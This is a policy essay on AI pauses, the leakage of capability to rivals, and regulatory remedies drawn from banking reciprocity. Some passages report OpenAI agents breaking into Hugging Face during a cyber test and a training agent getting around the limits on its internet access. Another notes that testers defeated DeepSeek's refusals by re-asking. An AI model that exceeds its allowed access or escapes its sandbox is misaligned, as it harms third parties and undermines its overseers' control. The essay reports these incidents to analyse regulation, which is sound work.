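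In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks its developer, Moonshot, chose to report, and Opus 4.8 on 30. British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cyberattack ability. Their tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

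General rankings can therefore mislead a regulator who is worried about one dangerous skill. AISI's cyber tests are more useful here, but their results differed. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that open-weight developers may not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two American models made in April 2026.

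All these figures probably understate the American lead. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train toward the public tests. It also notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models. A restricted developer might be using a stronger model internally, which no public comparison would include.

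A percentage gap between models' scores can't easily be converted into a lag in months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Stanford's 2025 index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. At that rate, China would have caught up in about three more months, but the 2026 index put the gap at 2.7%. A small percentage gap and a lag of several months can both be correct, since models with nearly equal average scores may still differ on the hardest tasks.

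### Whether foreign developers would speed up

A pause can delay the frontier of AI development at most until the nearest unrestricted rival catches up. When a restriction binds only one American developer, that rival is usually another American company. Chinese developers determine the maximum delay only if the restriction also binds the leader's domestic rivals. Concern about China catching up is therefore a weaker objection to an order against one company than to a rule that binds every American developer.

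Foreign developers also depend on American resources. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, The Korea Times reports. Several Chinese companies dispute that distillation explains their progress. In November, Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek was struggling with American companies' stronger defenses against distillation. If both reports are right, an order that took the leading American model off the market would slow its followers, but one that only stopped training and left the existing model on sale would not, at least at first.

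Chinese developers might still gain customers and revenue, and they are reducing their dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek, for example, is adapting its software to Huawei chips. The effect on how fast they advance could therefore change over a few years, so an estimate made in 2026 may soon be out of date. No published study has yet shown a foreign developer advancing faster because a government restricted an American one. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the June order, but Z.ai must have trained it well before.

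### Models that nobody can withdraw

Once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, an order to that developer can't take the model out of circulation. On July 27, 2026, eleven days after it announced Kimi K3, Moonshot posted the weights for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If the Chinese government ordered Moonshot the next day to stop offering the model, the company could close its own service and cancel future updates, but it could not delete the copies that others had made.

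According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, screen their requests or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Running the largest models still takes many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia B300 chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 20 chips. An individual could not run the full model at home, but a small company could rent 20 chips for about $3,500 a day at the November price of $7.19 per chip per hour. Compressed versions would need fewer chips.

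A government could instead regulate the cloud companies that host the model and the websites that distribute it. That would make the model harder to find and more expensive to use, especially for ordinary customers, but it would do little about a hacking group that already had a copy and its own servers. The leakage rate could be close to 100% for the users the regulator cares about most. The risk per user could also rise, since an independent host may remove safeguards that the developer had kept.

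A restriction on a closed model also works only for a limited time. In June 2026 anyone could download a model that did as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as the best closed models of February. If a regulator had barred those closed models from sale, the same level of skill might have become public about four months later, without the closed models' safeguards. It might also have taken longer, because developers trying to catch up would not have had those models to learn from.

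An order to a developer is therefore most effective before the developer publishes the weights. After that, an order can still stop the developer's next model, which may matter more as the published one becomes outdated.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under lighter rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a country with fewer. The essay gives no example of an AI developer that did so.

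Lancieri and colleagues give a more careful account, in which governments and companies respond to each other in turn. A government decides whether to regulate, then each company decides whether to comply or evade. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or strengthen enforcement, and a company facing stronger enforcement may leave the market.

Suppose a company earns €500 million a year in a country, and complying with a new rule would cost it €100 million a year. If it expects fines of only €50 million for ignoring the rule, it will evade. If the government raises the expected fines to €200 million, complying becomes cheaper than evading. If compliance and the expected fines would each cost more than €500 million, the company would do better to leave. A large market can enforce stricter rules than a small one because companies have more to lose by leaving it.

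*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) examines the trade-off governments face between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit the gaps if countries tolerate differences between their rules, but if each country insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on control in areas such as computing infrastructure and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also warn that companies may play governments against one another until the rules everywhere suit the companies.

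That warning is close to the central claim of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri. He argues that governments and companies use the fear of foreign rivals to prevent regulation, and calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from 781 proposed state AI bills. Google asked that federal law override state rules on frontier models, partly on national security grounds. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement.

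Abiri thinks the case against regulation needs three assumptions: that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than rushing out models takes away. The lag estimates support his doubts about the first assumption, since American developers have stayed ahead for years but their lead has never grown beyond about a year.

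His evidence on delay is less relevant to restrictions on one firm. He cites British financial firms that raised more money after testing products under a regulator's supervision, and American companies that found a risk-management framework streamlined their internal reviews. Those examples suggest that clear rules for everyone can impose little burden. A ban on training at a single developer deliberately places a large burden on that developer and none on its rivals.

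A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Leakage to Britain's foreign bank branches was real, and banks could have cited it honestly when arguing against higher capital requirements. But a company that objects to a restriction because of leakage should be able to say how much would leak, to whom and how quickly. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, describes asking a version of this question. People in Washington told her that the United States should widen its lead over China so that it could slow down more comfortably, but when she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

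Qian quotes Amodei's view that the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown outlasted that lead. Read literally, this allows a slowdown of several months on current estimates. Qian worries that officials will always want a larger lead before they regulate. If so, fear of leakage could block a rule even when the measured lead is long enough to allow it.

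### Laws that follow the product

A government can make relocation less useful by regulating what companies sell in its territory, wherever they develop it. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act also applies to foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU. A recruitment company outside the EU that runs an AI system on job applications for a French employer could therefore have to follow the Act.

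Under such a law, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would owe the EU the same duties. The largest fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion.

The AI Act also binds competitors who sell in the same market, as the mortgage limits in the banking research did, so a customer in Paris can't avoid its safety rules by switching between American and Chinese suppliers. Outside the EU, a company in Brazil or Japan can still buy the model without those protections, unless the developer decides that one version for the whole world is cheaper than two. The tendency of EU rules to spread this way is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required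 them, but they doubt that the AI Act will spread in the same way soon. Testing requirements could spread more easily than limits on access, because a developer that tests a model once has tested it for every market, but it can limit access for European users alone.

A country's restrictions on AI are hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the authority could not recall the model weights that DeepSeek had published.

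Enforcement also takes expertise. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the Act passed, judged that the EU had enough power to impose penalties but noted doubts about how well its regulators understood AI. The clause on output is particularly hard to enforce because a report or software program shows little sign of which model helped produce it.

The Act also applies only when a model is sold or used in Europe, so it does not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model in another country and uses it only there. China's 2023 rules have a similar gap, since they cover only services offered to the public. Laws like these can protect people in one market from a restricted model, but they cannot stop developers in other countries from building one.

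## Pauses by one company and rules that bind them all

A single government could set rules for every leading American developer, but the only pauses in training in 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI paused work in August and September, and Anthropic delayed its next big training run from November to January. Rivals kept releasing models in those weeks, which is consistent with both leakage and ordinary competition.

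### What OpenAI stopped

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI responded with its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a wider stoppage, in which OpenAI also barred its most capable models from research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI let jobs resume as it checked them and moved them to more secure systems, but a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

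Some of the burden will continue after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a job that used 1,000 chips now needs about 1,200. A rival that monitors its models less closely can use the other 200 for research.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a September staff meeting Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, was using so much capacity. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, since it can use some of its training chips to serve customers.

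On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Within days OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was ready to give its competitors time, and suspected it was partly seeking publicity. OpenAI later called the pause a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

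*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra or try Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on September 22. Anthropic must have prepared that launch long before OpenAI's pause, so its timing is weak evidence of how rivals respond.

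### Anthropic's delay and the trouble with checking it

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behavior matches what people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it in January.

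UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 others. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up for part of the delay.

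The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also kept selling new products. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, although it later held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. The blog mainly complains that outsiders cannot verify the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

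The same writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something. The company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, and a company that makes false statements to investors risks being sued. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. These are decent reasons to think that Anthropic delayed a training run, but they don't show how much progress it gave up, which depends on what its staff and chips did in the meantime.

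In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The winter delay is shorter, at six weeks, and it sets the frontier back by that much only if the nearest rival is at least six weeks behind.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also had to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business performed. If a delay made its models look dated, it would lose sales while most of its costs continued.

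An earlier draft of Anthropic's S-1 went further than the final version, describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the final version that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond accepting outside evaluators, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A limit on AI-driven research that bound only Anthropic would therefore restrict a central part of its business plan.

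Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. Anthropic's warnings therefore cover what it thought could happen, which may be worse than what it expected. Investors seemed unworried by the November announcement. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close because MSCI was adding it to its share indexes.

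### Google's releases in the same weeks

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, days after OpenAI's second pause. It opened the model to everyone on October 13, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Three more Gemini 4 models followed in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026): Carbon for complex projects, Hydrogen for everyday coding, and Neon for working with files such as spreadsheets.

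Google had planned this burst before either rival announced a pause. In July, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that pretraining for Gemini 4 had started and that he expected new models on "almost a monthly cadence", according to Financial Express' *Inside Gemini 4* (2026). Argon was also late. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google had dropped Argon's predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

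Google may still have benefited from its rivals' caution, because Neon faced less new competition than it otherwise might have. But a company that was releasing models as fast as it could in July had little room to respond to a pause in September. No public evidence shows that Google changed its plans afterwards, such as by moving up a launch date or increasing a training budget.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

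Both companies' safety policies reflect concern about leakage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

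Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. The October prospectus suggests that Anthropic's basic position had not changed. The delay announced in November went beyond what the February version required.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's release has raised the risk, announce the change publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the danger. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety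 rules after the Hugging Face attack, so this wording may change.

The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 and keep its promise. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, and one company would have moved the industry from 10 to about 5.

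### The incentive to continue

A simple game shows why each company might keep going even if both would prefer to stop. Developers A and B share a market worth 10 points. Each gets 5 if both pause or both continue. If only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each developer that continues also adds 2 points of expected harm from accidents and misuse, and each company suffers the full amount.

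| A's choice | B's choice | Business for A and B | Harm to each | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pause | Continue | 2 and 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Continue | Pause | 8 and 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Continue | Continue | 5 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 points by continuing and 5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A is better off continuing either way, and so is B, so both continue and get 1 point each instead of the 5 each they would get if both paused. A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would make pausing better for each of them, whatever the other did.

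This result depends on leakage. When A pauses alone, it loses 3 points of business and B gains all 3, a leakage rate of 100%. If the rate were about a third, as found among British banks, B would gain only 1 point and finish with 4, less than the 5 it would get by pausing too. Each company would then want to pause if it was more than 50% sure that the other would. So a reliable way to check on each other might be enough where leakage is low, but the companies need an enforceable rule where it is high.

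Safety motives can also keep developers from pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first and 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But its rivals may rate themselves just as highly, in which case they all continue for the sake of safety.

### From conditional pledges to draft laws

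In June 2026 Anthropic said it could support a slowdown if the other leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Tech Trenches complained that such a pledge never has to be kept, because one rival will always refuse. The game suggests a more charitable reading, since a company that would pause if its rivals did has good reason to make its offer conditional, but an outsider cannot tell that company from one that never intends to pause.

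In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter that, according to Fist and Khan, asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it on social media. Most signers seem to have wanted a limit on sudden acceleration. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. A government could therefore do much of what the letter asks without stopping any current training run.

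By November Amodei was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes five principles for federal legislation:

- Developers would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models and could block a dangerous one.
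- Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, would check safety practices from within.
- A waiting period would limit how fast AI can help to build its own successors.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

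Anthropic had been pitching a narrower bill to Congress a few weeks earlier. According to Tech Trenches, a leaked draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if it could show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such an order would apply to one model, so customers could move to rivals much as they could in June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the leak, an Anthropic official promised to reconsider that provision.

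OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, when it proposed shared safety standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Amodei within hours of his November essay. They wanted limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and they wanted developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. They said the standards should be common to all so that careful companies would not be put "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. But they named no threshold, date or enforcement agency.

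### Which routes the remedies close

If the same test result would stop any developer from selling or training a model, customers can't escape the rule by switching to a covered rival, and the rival can't use the pause to catch up. But the trigger needs a measure that works across companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute will remain an adequate measure for long, because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

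OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. One possible reason is that models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e^−260. If the first splits it into 130 tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the second splits it into 160, its perplexity is about 5.1, which looks better even though both models predict the passage equally well. A regulator would have to specify the text and the unit to average over, such as characters.

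A rule against absorbing a restricted developer's capacity would stop a rival from training more by renting the chips that developer gives up. The rule has to cover the rival's total training compute, because chips are interchangeable. Suppose a rival uses 200,000 chips for training and 100,000 to serve customers. If it rents 100,000 freed chips to serve its customers, it can train on all 300,000 of its own, 50% more than before. A temporary cap of 200,000 chips on training would prevent this and still let the freed chips serve the restricted developer's former customers. The rule would do little about staff, since an engineer in California can change jobs, and a ban on hiring her would punish her for her employer's restriction.

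A government could require cloud companies to identify anyone renting enough chips for a frontier training run, much as banks must identify their customers. This would close the routes through affiliates, shell companies and newly founded firms, which an order naming one developer can miss. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposed rule would miss domestic rivals in any case, because it covers only foreign customers.

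A provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how heavily the chips communicate with each other, even if it can't see the customer's data. Customers could split a run among several providers, though that makes training slower and harder. Developers with their own data centers, such as Google and Meta, would have to report on themselves. The reports should go only to the government, because Google rents chips to Anthropic, and a duty to investigate its customers could otherwise give it details of a competitor's training plans.

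Embedded evaluators address the problem that Tech Trenches raises, because they work inside the company and can see whether a training run has started. They could also observe internal use. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. Its researchers worked with the company from August 12 to October 29 and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are allowed to report whether a pause happened, which they could do without revealing how the model works. They also need to report to someone who can act, since evaluators can't stop a training run themselves.

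Under Amodei's proposal, a developer with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait would limit internal use of the model, which a ban on release would still allow.

Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the old pace, and the new model multiplies that pace by k. With a wait of w days, the work takes:

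w + (180 − w) / k days

| Effect of the new model on research speed | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 4 times faster | 45 days | 56 days | 90 days | 113 days |
| 10 times faster | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The wait matters more as AI gets better at research. With a twofold speedup, a 90-day wait makes the step 1.5 times as long, and with a tenfold speedup it makes the step more than five times as long. No step can be much shorter than the wait. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei's comparison with a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

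Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, which sets it back seven days in the first row of the table. A company that waited 90 days alone would lose 45 days to an equally fast rival with each model, so a three-month lead would be gone after two models. A law would remove that disadvantage among the developers it covered. Someone would still have to judge which research counts as safety work, because a better method for monitoring a model may also help train it. Amodei would give evaluators a part in that judgment, which Anthropic makes itself under its voluntary version.

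### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

American competitors can't safely solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay a product limits what customers can buy. In 1969 the Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay smog-reducing equipment, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

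Those agreements made products dirtier, whereas a pause in AI would aim to make them safer. But the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in its 1978 ruling on engineers. A company that violates antitrust law can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, its executives can face up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Public offers carry some risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after an executive used an earnings call to signal terms for ending a price war with its only major rival. The offer was a problem even without the rival's acceptance. A chief executive who announces that his company will pause if two named competitors do the same makes a similar offer, though regulators may see less reason to pursue one made for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses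 that didn't depend on anyone else, which carries much less legal risk.

A statute that binds every company removes most of the antitrust risk, because each company is obeying the government and doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. Competitors can also lobby for such a law together, since courts protect joint requests to government even when the result would limit competition. Congress could instead authorize an agreement among the companies. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides no such defense, because a president can't create an antitrust exemption by signing a voluntary accord.

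### The case that common rules protect the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

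Rules that bind every developer can weigh more on small ones, because some compliance costs are fixed. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is about 0.14% of the $35 billion in revenue Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026, but 10% for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Something similar happened after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week later, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors was about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

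Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a startup that builds products on other companies' models would have no direct compliance costs. The burden would fall on the few well-funded companies trying to catch up. A waiting period could even help these companies if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, because the leader has to wait while a follower with a weaker model carries on. Mandatory testing and licensing are more likely to protect incumbents, because every developer near the frontier has to pay for them, whatever its size.

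The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts the charge of capture for a different reason. Companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, he argues, while the debate over AI is public and voters distrust the industry. His argument is less reassuring about how the law would be run than about how it would be passed, since the agency would set its thresholds over many years, mostly in technical meetings where the largest developers would have the most staff and data. Congress could reduce the problem by funding the tests with a levy on developers' revenue, so that a company with one-tenth the revenue would pay one-tenth as much.

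## Agreements between countries

A federal law could bind every leading American developer, but DeepSeek would still operate under Chinese law and Mistral under French law. Bank regulators had the same problem with foreign branches, and in 2010 the Basel III standards gave them a partial remedy called reciprocity. When one country tightens a rule covered by reciprocity, regulators elsewhere apply the tighter rule to their own banks' lending in that country.

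### How reciprocity works in banking

Regulators raise the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold, when lending grows too fast. Suppose country A raises its buffer from zero to 2%, and a company there wants to borrow €100 million at a 100% risk weight. A bank from A needs €12.5 million of capital: €8 million for the basic minimum, €2.5 million for a buffer that Basel III requires at all times and €2 million for the countercyclical buffer. If a bank from country B has a branch in A, B's regulator sets the branch's capital requirement. If that regulator ignored A's decision, the branch could make the same loan with €10.5 million and charge less.

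Under reciprocity, the regulators act in this order:

1. A's regulator announces the new rate, usually up to a year before it takes effect, and tells other regulators.
2. B's regulator makes its banks apply A's rate to their loans to borrowers in A, whether a branch in A or the head office in B makes the loan.
3. Each bank combines the rates of all the countries it lends in, weighting each rate by that country's share of the bank's private lending, measured by risk.
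4. B's regulator limits dividends and bonuses at any bank that falls short.

If a bank from B has €20 billion of risk-weighted loans in A and €80 billion at home, where the buffer is zero, its requirement is:

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0% = 0.4%

A rate of 0.4% on all €100 billion comes to €400 million, which is 2% of the loans in A. The branch now needs €12.5 million for the company's loan, as its local competitors do, and the bank's lending at home costs no more than before.

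Regulators must match another country's rate only up to 2.5%. If A set its buffer at 4%, its own banks would need €14.5 million for the loan, but the branch would need only €13 million unless B's regulator chose to match the full rate. EU law also makes matching compulsory up to 2.5%, and the EU has extended reciprocity to other rules. In December 2015 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, set up a voluntary scheme. A country that adopts a rule can ask the board to recommend it to the others, which then apply it to their own banks' lending in that country.

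Sweden needed other countries' help to enforce a mortgage rule when Nordea, a very large Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in October 2018. Sweden's regulator required Swedish banks to count at least 25% of the value of their mortgages when calculating capital requirements. The move would turn Nordea's Swedish business into a foreign branch, outside that rule. Nordea had other reasons to move, but the regulator rewrote the rule so that other countries could adopt it, and the European Systemic Risk Board recommended that they do so.

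### What reciprocity leaves open

Reciprocity seems to slow foreign banks' lending. David Chen and Christian Friedrich of the Bank of Canada found that when a foreign country announced a one-point increase in its buffer, growth in Canadian banks' cross-border lending to that country fell by 12 to 17 percentage points. In Britain before reciprocity, foreign branches replaced about a third of the lending that local banks cut. The two findings come from different rules and periods, so comparing them doesn't measure how much leakage reciprocity prevents.

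The largest gap is nonbank lenders, which hold about half of the world's financial assets and aren't subject to the buffer. In the study of German companies with foreign subsidiaries, the parents made up for lost bank credit partly by borrowing from nonbanks at home. Reciprocity couldn't prevent this because the borrower was now a German company, and Germany's buffer was zero.

Reciprocity also covers only rules that apply to all lending in a country. When Britain's regulator raised a bank's capital requirement between 1998 and 2007, it was making a judgment about that bank. Today's Basel rules would not require foreign regulators to respond to such a decision. An order against one AI developer is more like that decision than like a countercyclical buffer.

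### What a second country would have to do for AI

Suppose country A stops developer X from selling a model because its safeguards fail a test. Country B could help in three ways.

| What B does | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses X data-center capacity | X moving the restricted work to B | B's own developers winning X's customers |
| Applies the same test to its own developers | Sales by B's developers if their models fail too | Sales by developers in a third country |
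| Bars X's model from its market | Sales through X's affiliates and partners in B | Downloaded copies and hidden foreign accounts |

Something like the first measure already exists for exports that could help to make weapons. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that countries in the export-control groups follow a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer refused by one can't simply turn to another. A similar pledge for AI would make cloud companies in B consult A before renting X a large block of chips. This would make it harder for X to relocate but wouldn't restrict its rivals in B.

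The second measure is the closest equivalent to the bank buffer. Suppose X loses 100 units of sales, of which 40 go to rivals in A, 25 to developers in B and 15 to developers in country C, while customers give up on the other 20. Leakage is 80%. If A applied the test to all its developers and they all failed, leakage would fall to 67%, assuming the customers who would have moved to rivals in A split among the remaining options in the same proportions as the others. If B's developers also faced the test and failed, leakage would fall to 43%. Customers could still move to any developer in B that passed.

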